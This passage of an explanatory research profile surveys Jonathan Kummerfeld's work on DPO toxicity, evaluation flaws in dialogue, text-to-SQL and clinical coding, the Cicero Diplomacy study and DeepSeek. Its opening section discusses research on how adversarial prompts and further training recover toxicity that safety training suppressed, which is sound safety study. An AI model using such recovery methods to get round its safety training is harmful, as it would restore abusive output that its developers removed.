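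Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues report that adversarial prompts and further training can bring toxicity back after DPO and similar methods. This fits the view that models keep the ability to produce toxic text, but it does not show which neurons are responsible. Researchers would have to compare the toxic neurons' activations on adversarial prompts that succeed and those that fail. If toxicity returned while those neurons stayed inactive, the 2024 explanation would be wrong for those prompts.

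Yang and colleagues suggest a different weak point. They argue that because DPO spreads its effect so thinly, a small disruption anywhere in the model could bring the harmful behaviour back. They did not test jailbreaks either, and it is not obvious that a thinly spread effect is fragile. If 100,000 neurons each carry a tiny part of the effect, disturbing a few hundred at random should do little. To have a large effect, a disturbance has to push many neurons in the same direction, which the 1 percent edits do on purpose.

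The models in these experiments also differ from the ones people usually jailbreak. Both papers took pretrained models and trained them to continue a sentence without abuse, whereas a chatbot has learned to refuse requests. Refusal may depend on different mechanisms, so an explanation of how a model stops swearing may not apply to it. Atil and colleagues cite 2025 work by Du and colleagues, who found that the internal direction for refusal changes substantially in post-training while the one for truthfulness stays much the same.

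### Can training remove an ability?

Researchers often call safety training "shallow", but they do not all mean the same thing. In the work on toxicity, the word refers to small changes: the weights barely move and the old neurons remain. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, in a paper for ICLR 2025, use it for safety training that acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer. One can express their sense of the word by comparing the trained model with the original at each position $t$ of an answer $y$ to a prompt $w$:

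$$D_t = \text{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid w, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid w, y_{<t})\right).$$

Training is shallow in this sense if $D_t$ is large for the first few tokens and small after that. The size of the weight changes doesn't determine whether training is shallow, because tiny changes can alter the predictions at every position and large ones might affect only the opening words. Yang and colleagues say their result extends Qi's, but they average activations over 20 generated tokens, so they cannot tell whether DPO's effect fades as the text goes on.

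The "wrappers" that Jain and colleagues (2023) describe sit in the late layers and leave most of the model's earlier abilities intact. DPO's changes extend across the whole network, so they are not wrappers of this kind, but both lines of work agree that the old ability survives. Yang's team did find that the reduction in toxicity tends to grow toward the later layers, though they concede that their last-layer probe may partly explain this.

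DPO's loss does not favour removing an ability, so none of this means that training cannot remove one. Lee and colleagues asked in 2024 whether training could eliminate the toxic regions, perhaps by updating only the weights that produce toxicity. The later result from zeroing 128 neurons makes such selective updating look unpromising, at least if those neurons are the target.

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues instead put the internal vectors into the loss. Their method, REPO, trains on the same kind of pairs as DPO. A small classifier takes the vector for each token after the last block and tries to tell whether it comes from the toxic or the harmless continuation. The language model trains to make the classifier fail, while another term keeps its predictions on harmless text close to the original:

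$$\min_{\theta}\; a\, L_{\text{retain}} - (1-a)\, L_{\text{classifier}}.$$

$L_{\text{classifier}}$ is the classifier's error, so the minus sign rewards the language model for increasing it, and $a$ sets the balance between the two aims. The next-token scores are a linear function of this last vector. If the vectors for toxic and harmless text match, so do the predictions, and the model has no basis for continuing the toxicity.

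On toxic examples from the paired data, GPT2-small's toxicity was 0.096 after REPO and 0.151 after DPO. REPO also changed the toxicity-encoding neurons more deeply than DPO did, and its effect held up better when the team tried to bring the toxicity back. The choice of loss evidently matters, but it is harder to say whether the ability is gone, because a different attempt at recovery might succeed. The study also tested no model larger than Gemma 2B.

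Atil and colleagues take the bypass claim as a reason to try unlearning, which means training a model to lose something it has learned. They do not test the claim itself. A method designed for dangerous knowledge reduced toxicity by only 2 to 3 percent in their experiments. They then trained nine layers at once, each with its own probe $W^{i}$, and penalised the overlap between the probe and the model's vector $h^{i}$ for the last token of a toxic text:

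$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i} \left(h^{i} \cdot W^{i}\right)^2\right].$$

This reduced toxicity by 6 to 24 percent across four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The reduction supports the view that toxicity is not confined to one place. But the main score combines the toxicity of the output with performance on a general knowledge test, and a model that merely bypasses its toxic neurons could do well on both.

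Filtering abuse out of the pretraining data might keep the ability from forming, but it would not show whether later training can remove it. Removing it completely could also make a model worse at recognising abuse, because recognition depends on some internal difference between abusive and harmless text, and REPO trains that difference away. A developer who wants a model to moderate comments may prefer one that can still distinguish the two, even if the same information makes the toxicity easier to recover.

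## Kummerfeld on evaluation, chatbots and research practice

A low toxicity score does not show whether a model has lost the ability to write abuse or has only stopped using it. Much of Kummerfeld's other research also concerns the gap between what a test measures and what people want to know about a system. In his University of Sydney profile, he answers a question about ethical challenges by discussing metrics. He says academic work often aims for accuracy on one benchmark dataset, which makes progress easy to measure. But "no metric is perfect", so researchers may optimise a system for the score and cause unforeseen side effects. He suggests that one solution is to build systems and test them with people in careful studies.

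### Untangling chat

In a busy chat channel, several conversations run at once in a single stream of messages. Disentanglement means working out which message answers which. In one log from a support channel for Ubuntu, a version of Linux, a user asks for a program that shrinks photos. The next reply is "yes", but it answers someone else's earlier question about a package manager. A dialogue system trained on the raw log would learn that "yes" is a sensible answer to the question about photos.

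In *A Large-Scale Corpus for Conversation Disentanglement* (2018, final version 2019), Kummerfeld, Athreya and colleagues labelled 77,563 messages by hand, 16 times as many as all earlier public datasets combined. All but 2,600 come from the Ubuntu channel, and the samples span 2004 to 2018. Five annotators with a background in computer science linked each message to the message or messages it answers, or to itself if it started a conversation. Messages connected by these links form a conversation. The labelling took about 240 hours, and one annotator spent another 15 hours settling disagreements, mainly in the development and test data.

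The annotators agreed fairly well on links. The team measured this with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate one would expect by chance. It was 0.74 on the test set. On whole conversations they agreed much less, with an exact-match score of 49.5 out of 100, because one different link can merge two conversations. So a program that fails to reproduce every conversation exactly isn't necessarily a bad one.

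The team then used the labels to check a dataset that Ryan Lowe and colleagues had released in 2015, which more than 300 papers had cited. Lowe's team had used a few rules to extract its 930,000 conversations from the same Ubuntu channel. On the new test set, only 10.8 percent of the conversations that the rules produced were exactly right. Dialogue researchers mostly use just the opening part of a conversation, so Kummerfeld and his coauthors also counted as correct those whose only fault was stopping too early, which raised the figure to 20 percent. Another 58 percent lacked messages, 3 percent had messages from other conversations, and 19 percent had both faults. In 47 percent of cases the first message was not the real start, so the question being answered was often missing.

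Some of the rules rest on assumptions that the labelled data contradict. For example, 37.7 percent of the opening questions that got a reply got several, whereas the rules assume that two people rarely respond to the same one.

The benchmark scores gave little sign of the errors in the old dataset. The team trained a dialogue model to pick the next message in a conversation. It ranked the right message first 72 percent of the time with the old dataset for both training and testing, and 74 percent of the time with conversations extracted by the team's own program. The scores differ this little even though the new program gets about three times as many conversations exactly right. A model can evidently do well on broken conversations if it also learned from broken ones. But the errors would not have led anyone to choose the wrong dialogue model, because the better of the two the team tried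 was better on both datasets.

*Structural Characterization for Dialogue Disentanglement* (2021) calls the corpus the largest and most influential benchmark for the task.

### Memorised database queries

Text-to-SQL systems let people who don't know SQL, a language for getting information out of databases, ask for that information in ordinary English. The system translates each question into an SQL query. Catherine Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2018) found in *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology* that the usual way of testing these systems rewarded memorization. Finegan-Dollak and Kummerfeld contributed equally to the paper.

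Researchers normally divide their examples into training and test sets by question, so no pair of question and SQL query is in both. But many questions share a query. "Who teaches MATH 456 next semester?" and "Who's the professor for next semester's CHEM 789?" need the same SQL with a different course filled in. A system trained on one of them only has to recognise the other as the same kind of request.

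Suppose a small dataset has twelve questions, four of each kind below. The example questions come from the paper, and the rest is invented.

| Kind | Example | Condition in the SQL query |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | What courses does Professor Smith teach? | `teacher = 'Smith'` |
| Day | What courses meet on Fridays? | `day = 'Friday'` |
| Both | What courses that Professor Smith teaches meet on Fridays? | `teacher = 'Smith' AND day = 'Friday'` |

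If we divide by question, we might test on one question of each kind and train on the other nine. A program that stores three templates and fills in names can get all three test questions right. If we divide by query, all four questions of the last kind go into the test set and the other eight into training. The same program scores zero, because it has no template with both conditions. A system that has learned from other queries how to join two conditions could still get all four right.

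Finegan-Dollak and colleagues built such a template program as a baseline and compared it with neural systems. The table gives the percentage of correct queries, first with the data divided by question and then by query. Advising is the team's own set of students' questions about courses, ATIS is about flights, GeoQuery is about US geography, and the last two are about academic publications.

| Dataset | Template baseline | Neural model that can copy words | System by Iyer and colleagues (2017) |
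|---|---|---|---|
| Advising | 80 → 0 | 70 → 0 | 41 → 1 |
| ATIS | 46 → 0 | 51 → 32 | 45 → 17 |
| GeoQuery | 57 → 0 | 71 → 20 | 66 → 40 |
| Scholar | 52 → 0 | 59 → 5 | 44 → 3 |
| Academic | 0 → 0 | 81 → 74 | 76 → 70 |

The baseline cannot write a new query, so it always scores zero in the query split. Its scores in the question split are more informative, since it beat every neural system on Advising. The neural model with copying often behaved like the baseline. When the team divided Advising by query, 675 of the model's 705 test answers were queries it could have taken from elsewhere in the dataset, apart from the names. In Academic, almost every question has its own query, so the two splits are nearly the same and scores are only slightly lower in the query split.

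According to the paper, the older question split can still be useful if a dataset covers everything that users will ask. It then tests whether a system copes with different wording, which may be all its owner needs. The drop also depends on the notation. When the team retrained another system to produce logical formulas for ATIS and GeoQuery, the choice of split made little difference. The formulas follow the wording of the question more closely than SQL does, so two questions with the same SQL can have different formulas.

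Other researchers have since found further problems with the tests. *Recent Advances in Text-to-SQL* (2022) credits the query split to the 2018 paper and describes another, in which the test questions concern databases the system has never seen. Neither split corrects errors in scoring. A common method runs the system's query and the reference query on a test database and compares the results, so an incorrect query passes if it happens to return the same rows. *SpotIt* (2025) uses formal verification to check whether the two queries are equivalent. Under this check, ten leading methods lost accuracy by different amounts, which substantially changed their ranking.

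### Clinical coding

After a hospital stay, clinical coders read the patient's notes and assign standard codes for the diagnoses and procedures. Hospitals use these codes for billing. *Aligning AI Research with the Needs of Clinical Coding Workflows* (Gan, Rybinski and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on automating this work. Kummerfeld is the last of the four authors.

Many studies test only the 50 most common codes. In the American hospital records that most of them use, those codes make up 34 percent of all code assignments, and every hospital stay has at least one code outside the 50. Testing only these codes can also change which model looks best. One simple neural network beats a more elaborate model on the 50 codes but loses to it on the full set.

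The choice of metric can also mislead. Studies often report the AUC-ROC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random stay that should have a code than to a random stay that should not. The best model in the review scores above 95 percent, but none of the six models compared assigned exactly the right set of codes to more than 1.1 percent of stays.

The first number can be so high when a code is rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 stays should have the code, and a model ranks 100 wrong stays first, followed by the 10 right ones. Each right stay still outranks about 99 percent of the wrong ones, so the AUC-ROC is 0.99, but none of the model's top 100 suggestions is correct. Gan and his coauthors therefore recommend also reporting precision, the share of a model's suggestions that are right.

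For comparison, human coders in a British study of 50 cases got the full set right 54 percent of the time. The gap is real but hard to measure, because the American records come from intensive care and emergency patients, whose cases are unusually complex. The models are also old now. *Code Like Humans* (Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built on large language models that covers all 70,000-plus codes in the current classification. It does better than earlier systems on rare diagnoses, but trained classifiers still do better on common ones.

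Gan and colleagues suggest that AI could assist coders instead of replacing them, for example by pointing out a code that a person may have missed. They call for evaluating such tools with user studies that measure trust and satisfaction as well as accuracy and speed. Kummerfeld proposes something similar in his profile.

### Playing Diplomacy against Cicero

The work on chat, SQL and clinical codes found faults by examining data and metrics, while a study of Cicero, an AI that Meta introduced in 2022, used trials with people. Cicero plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time. Its results against people led some journalists to describe it as a skilled negotiator. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu, Kummerfeld and six colleagues (2024) asked whether it won by negotiating or by choosing good moves.

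They ran 24 games with two to four people in each, and copies of Cicero took the other seats. Cicero won 20 games, but that overstates its advantage a little, because it held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if every seat had been equally likely to win.

To measure persuasion, the team recorded each player's planned moves before the talking began. If $a$ is a move that one player suggests to another, the suggestion counts as persuasive when

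$$a \in A_{\text{final}} \quad\text{and}\quad a \notin A_{\text{intent}},$$

that is, when the other player makes the move without having planned it. People succeeded in 21.1 percent of their attempts to persuade other people, and Cicero in 10.9 percent. In a separate set of 180 games among copies of Cicero, the most helpful form of communication gained a player about 0.2 of a supply centre, the territories that decide the game. Playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. Cicero's strength therefore seems to lie mostly in its moves.

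Players may have ignored Cicero's suggestions because they distrusted bots, however good its arguments were. They knew that some opponents were bots, and by the end of a game they could usually tell which. They also lied to Cicero more, marking 273 of their messages to it and 45 of their messages to people as lies. The paper divides both numbers by all the messages people sent and gets 3.7 and 0.6 percent. As shares of the messages sent to each kind of opponent, they are about 5 and 2 percent, a smaller relative difference.

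The paper's conclusion that people are also more deceptive than Cicero is less secure. It relies partly on a program that detects broken promises, and only about half of the cases it flagged were real.

Trials like this are expensive. The 24 games took over 200 hours of people's time, and the team paid each player at least $70 per game. Kummerfeld's lab also works on a cheaper way to learn more about a model than a single score shows. He and Elena Glassman at Harvard develop ways to display large amounts of text so that a reader can quickly see patterns across it. He says in the profile that one use is to understand language models by looking at many of their outputs together.

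### DeepSeek and the demand for chips

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot that was about as good as OpenAI's leading model but built with fewer and weaker chips. Investors concluded that AI would need less hardware, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly a trillion Australian dollars in market value. Kummerfeld disagreed in *Why DeepSeek's AI leap only puts China in front for now* (2025), which the University of Sydney published on 31 January. The Jakarta Post reprinted it as *Why DeepSeek's AI leap puts China in front for now* (2025), a title that omits "only" and so loses much of his point.

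He gives four ways cheaper training could increase demand for chips. More companies could afford to train their own models. The largest companies could combine the new methods with their greater resources to build better models. Researchers could run more experiments on the same budget, and providers could offer many specialised models instead of one general one.

Economists know this pattern from coal and electricity, where greater efficiency has sometimes led to greater total use. Whether it happens depends on two quantities:

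$$\text{chips needed} = \text{amount of AI work} \times \text{chips per unit of work}.$$

If each unit of work needs a tenth as many chips, the total number of chips needed rises only if the amount of work grows more than tenfold. Kummerfeld gives reasons to expect growth but does not estimate how much, and he writes that DeepSeek's methods "could" expand demand. At the end he is more definite, saying that smaller models on home computers are likely to lead to more use of AI.

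Demand did grow, and Nvidia's data centre revenue has risen steeply since the article appeared. Investors who expected a lasting slump were wrong. But this does not prove Kummerfeld's explanation. Companies might have bought as many chips even if DeepSeek had never published its methods, because they wanted larger models or had more customers. Revenue also depends on chip prices. Testing his explanation would require knowing how much of the new work became worthwhile only because training got cheaper.

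He also forecast that DeepSeek was unlikely to hold a lasting lead and that first place would keep moving between companies. That has held up well. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released stronger models since then, and DeepSeek also has rivals in China, such as Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

The article also explains how DeepSeek trained its model, which connects it to his work on DPO. In the last phase of training a chatbot, Kummerfeld writes, there is no single correct answer, and the model learns that one output is better or worse than another. DPO does this with pairs. DeepSeek's method compares a larger set of outputs for the same prompt. It gives each output a reward $r_i$ and then computes

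$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

so an output counts as good if it beats the average of its group. With rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, for example, the first two get +1 and the others −1, and training makes the first two more likely. Kummerfeld thinks that this, together with a way of calculating and communicating at the same time so that computers do not sit idle, explains much of the saving. He calls the result a significant step, but smaller than the move to machine learning in the 1990s or to neural networks in the 2010s.

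Kummerfeld ranks DeepSeek below the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, which he considers truly open source, because the company released its model but revealed very little about the training data. He notes that the chatbot refuses to discuss free speech in China, but argues that developers can use DeepSeek's published methods without taking on its biases. That is right for the methods alone, but developers who build on the released model or train a new model on its answers may still inherit those biases.

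Kummerfeld is less committal about the future of the field. In the undated university profile, he asks whether language models will keep advancing rapidly or whether the "neural revolution" will slow down, as the statistical one of the 1990s and 2000s did. He predicts only that the technologies will spread. Progress has remained rapid through late 2026. The profile and the DeepSeek article touch on censorship and on who can see users' data, but neither discusses catastrophic risks from AI or how governments should regulate it, so we can't infer his views on those subjects from them.

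### Peer review

Kummerfeld also helped to run ACL Rolling Review, the peer-review system that the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) set up in 2021 after a rapid rise in submissions. Authors used to send a paper to one conference and, if it was rejected, start again with new reviewers at the next. Now they submit it to a shared pool, receive reviews, and then either take the paper and its reviews to a conference or revise it for another round. Discussion notes on LMU Munich's website describe the reviews as "sticky" because they stay with the paper.

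The system relies on software to match papers with reviewers, collect reviews and track deadlines. Kummerfeld was its chief technical officer by July 2023, when he and an editor-in-chief reported on it at the ACL's annual conference. According to the programme entry, ACL's *Plenary* (2023), they covered changes to how papers were matched with reviewers and statistics on how promptly reviews arrived. ACL's *Technical Open Review Chair Handbook*, written for the 2025 conference, lists him as a contact for complicated technical problems.

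He no longer holds the post. The Monash Foundation's biography still calls him co-chief technical officer, but ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Team* lists three other people in that role.

The reviewing workload has kept growing. ACL Rolling Review's *Call for Nominations of ARR co-Editors-in-Chief* (2025) reports more than 7,000 submissions in each of two recent ten-week cycles. At three reviews per paper, that is more than 21,000 reviews per cycle. In May 2026 the organisers required authors who submit papers to do more reviewing themselves (ACL Rolling Review, *ACL sustainable reviewing policy*). Reviewers with less time for each paper are less likely to notice a flawed test set or a badly chosen metric.

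Kummerfeld keeps reading notes on his website, sorted by topics such as language models, crowdsourcing and Diplomacy. The older blog posts there are mostly about single papers from 2017 to 2020, but one from September 2019 is called "Approaching Conferences". A September 2020 post is about CheckList, a method that tests a language model on many small, specific abilities instead of giving it one accuracy score.
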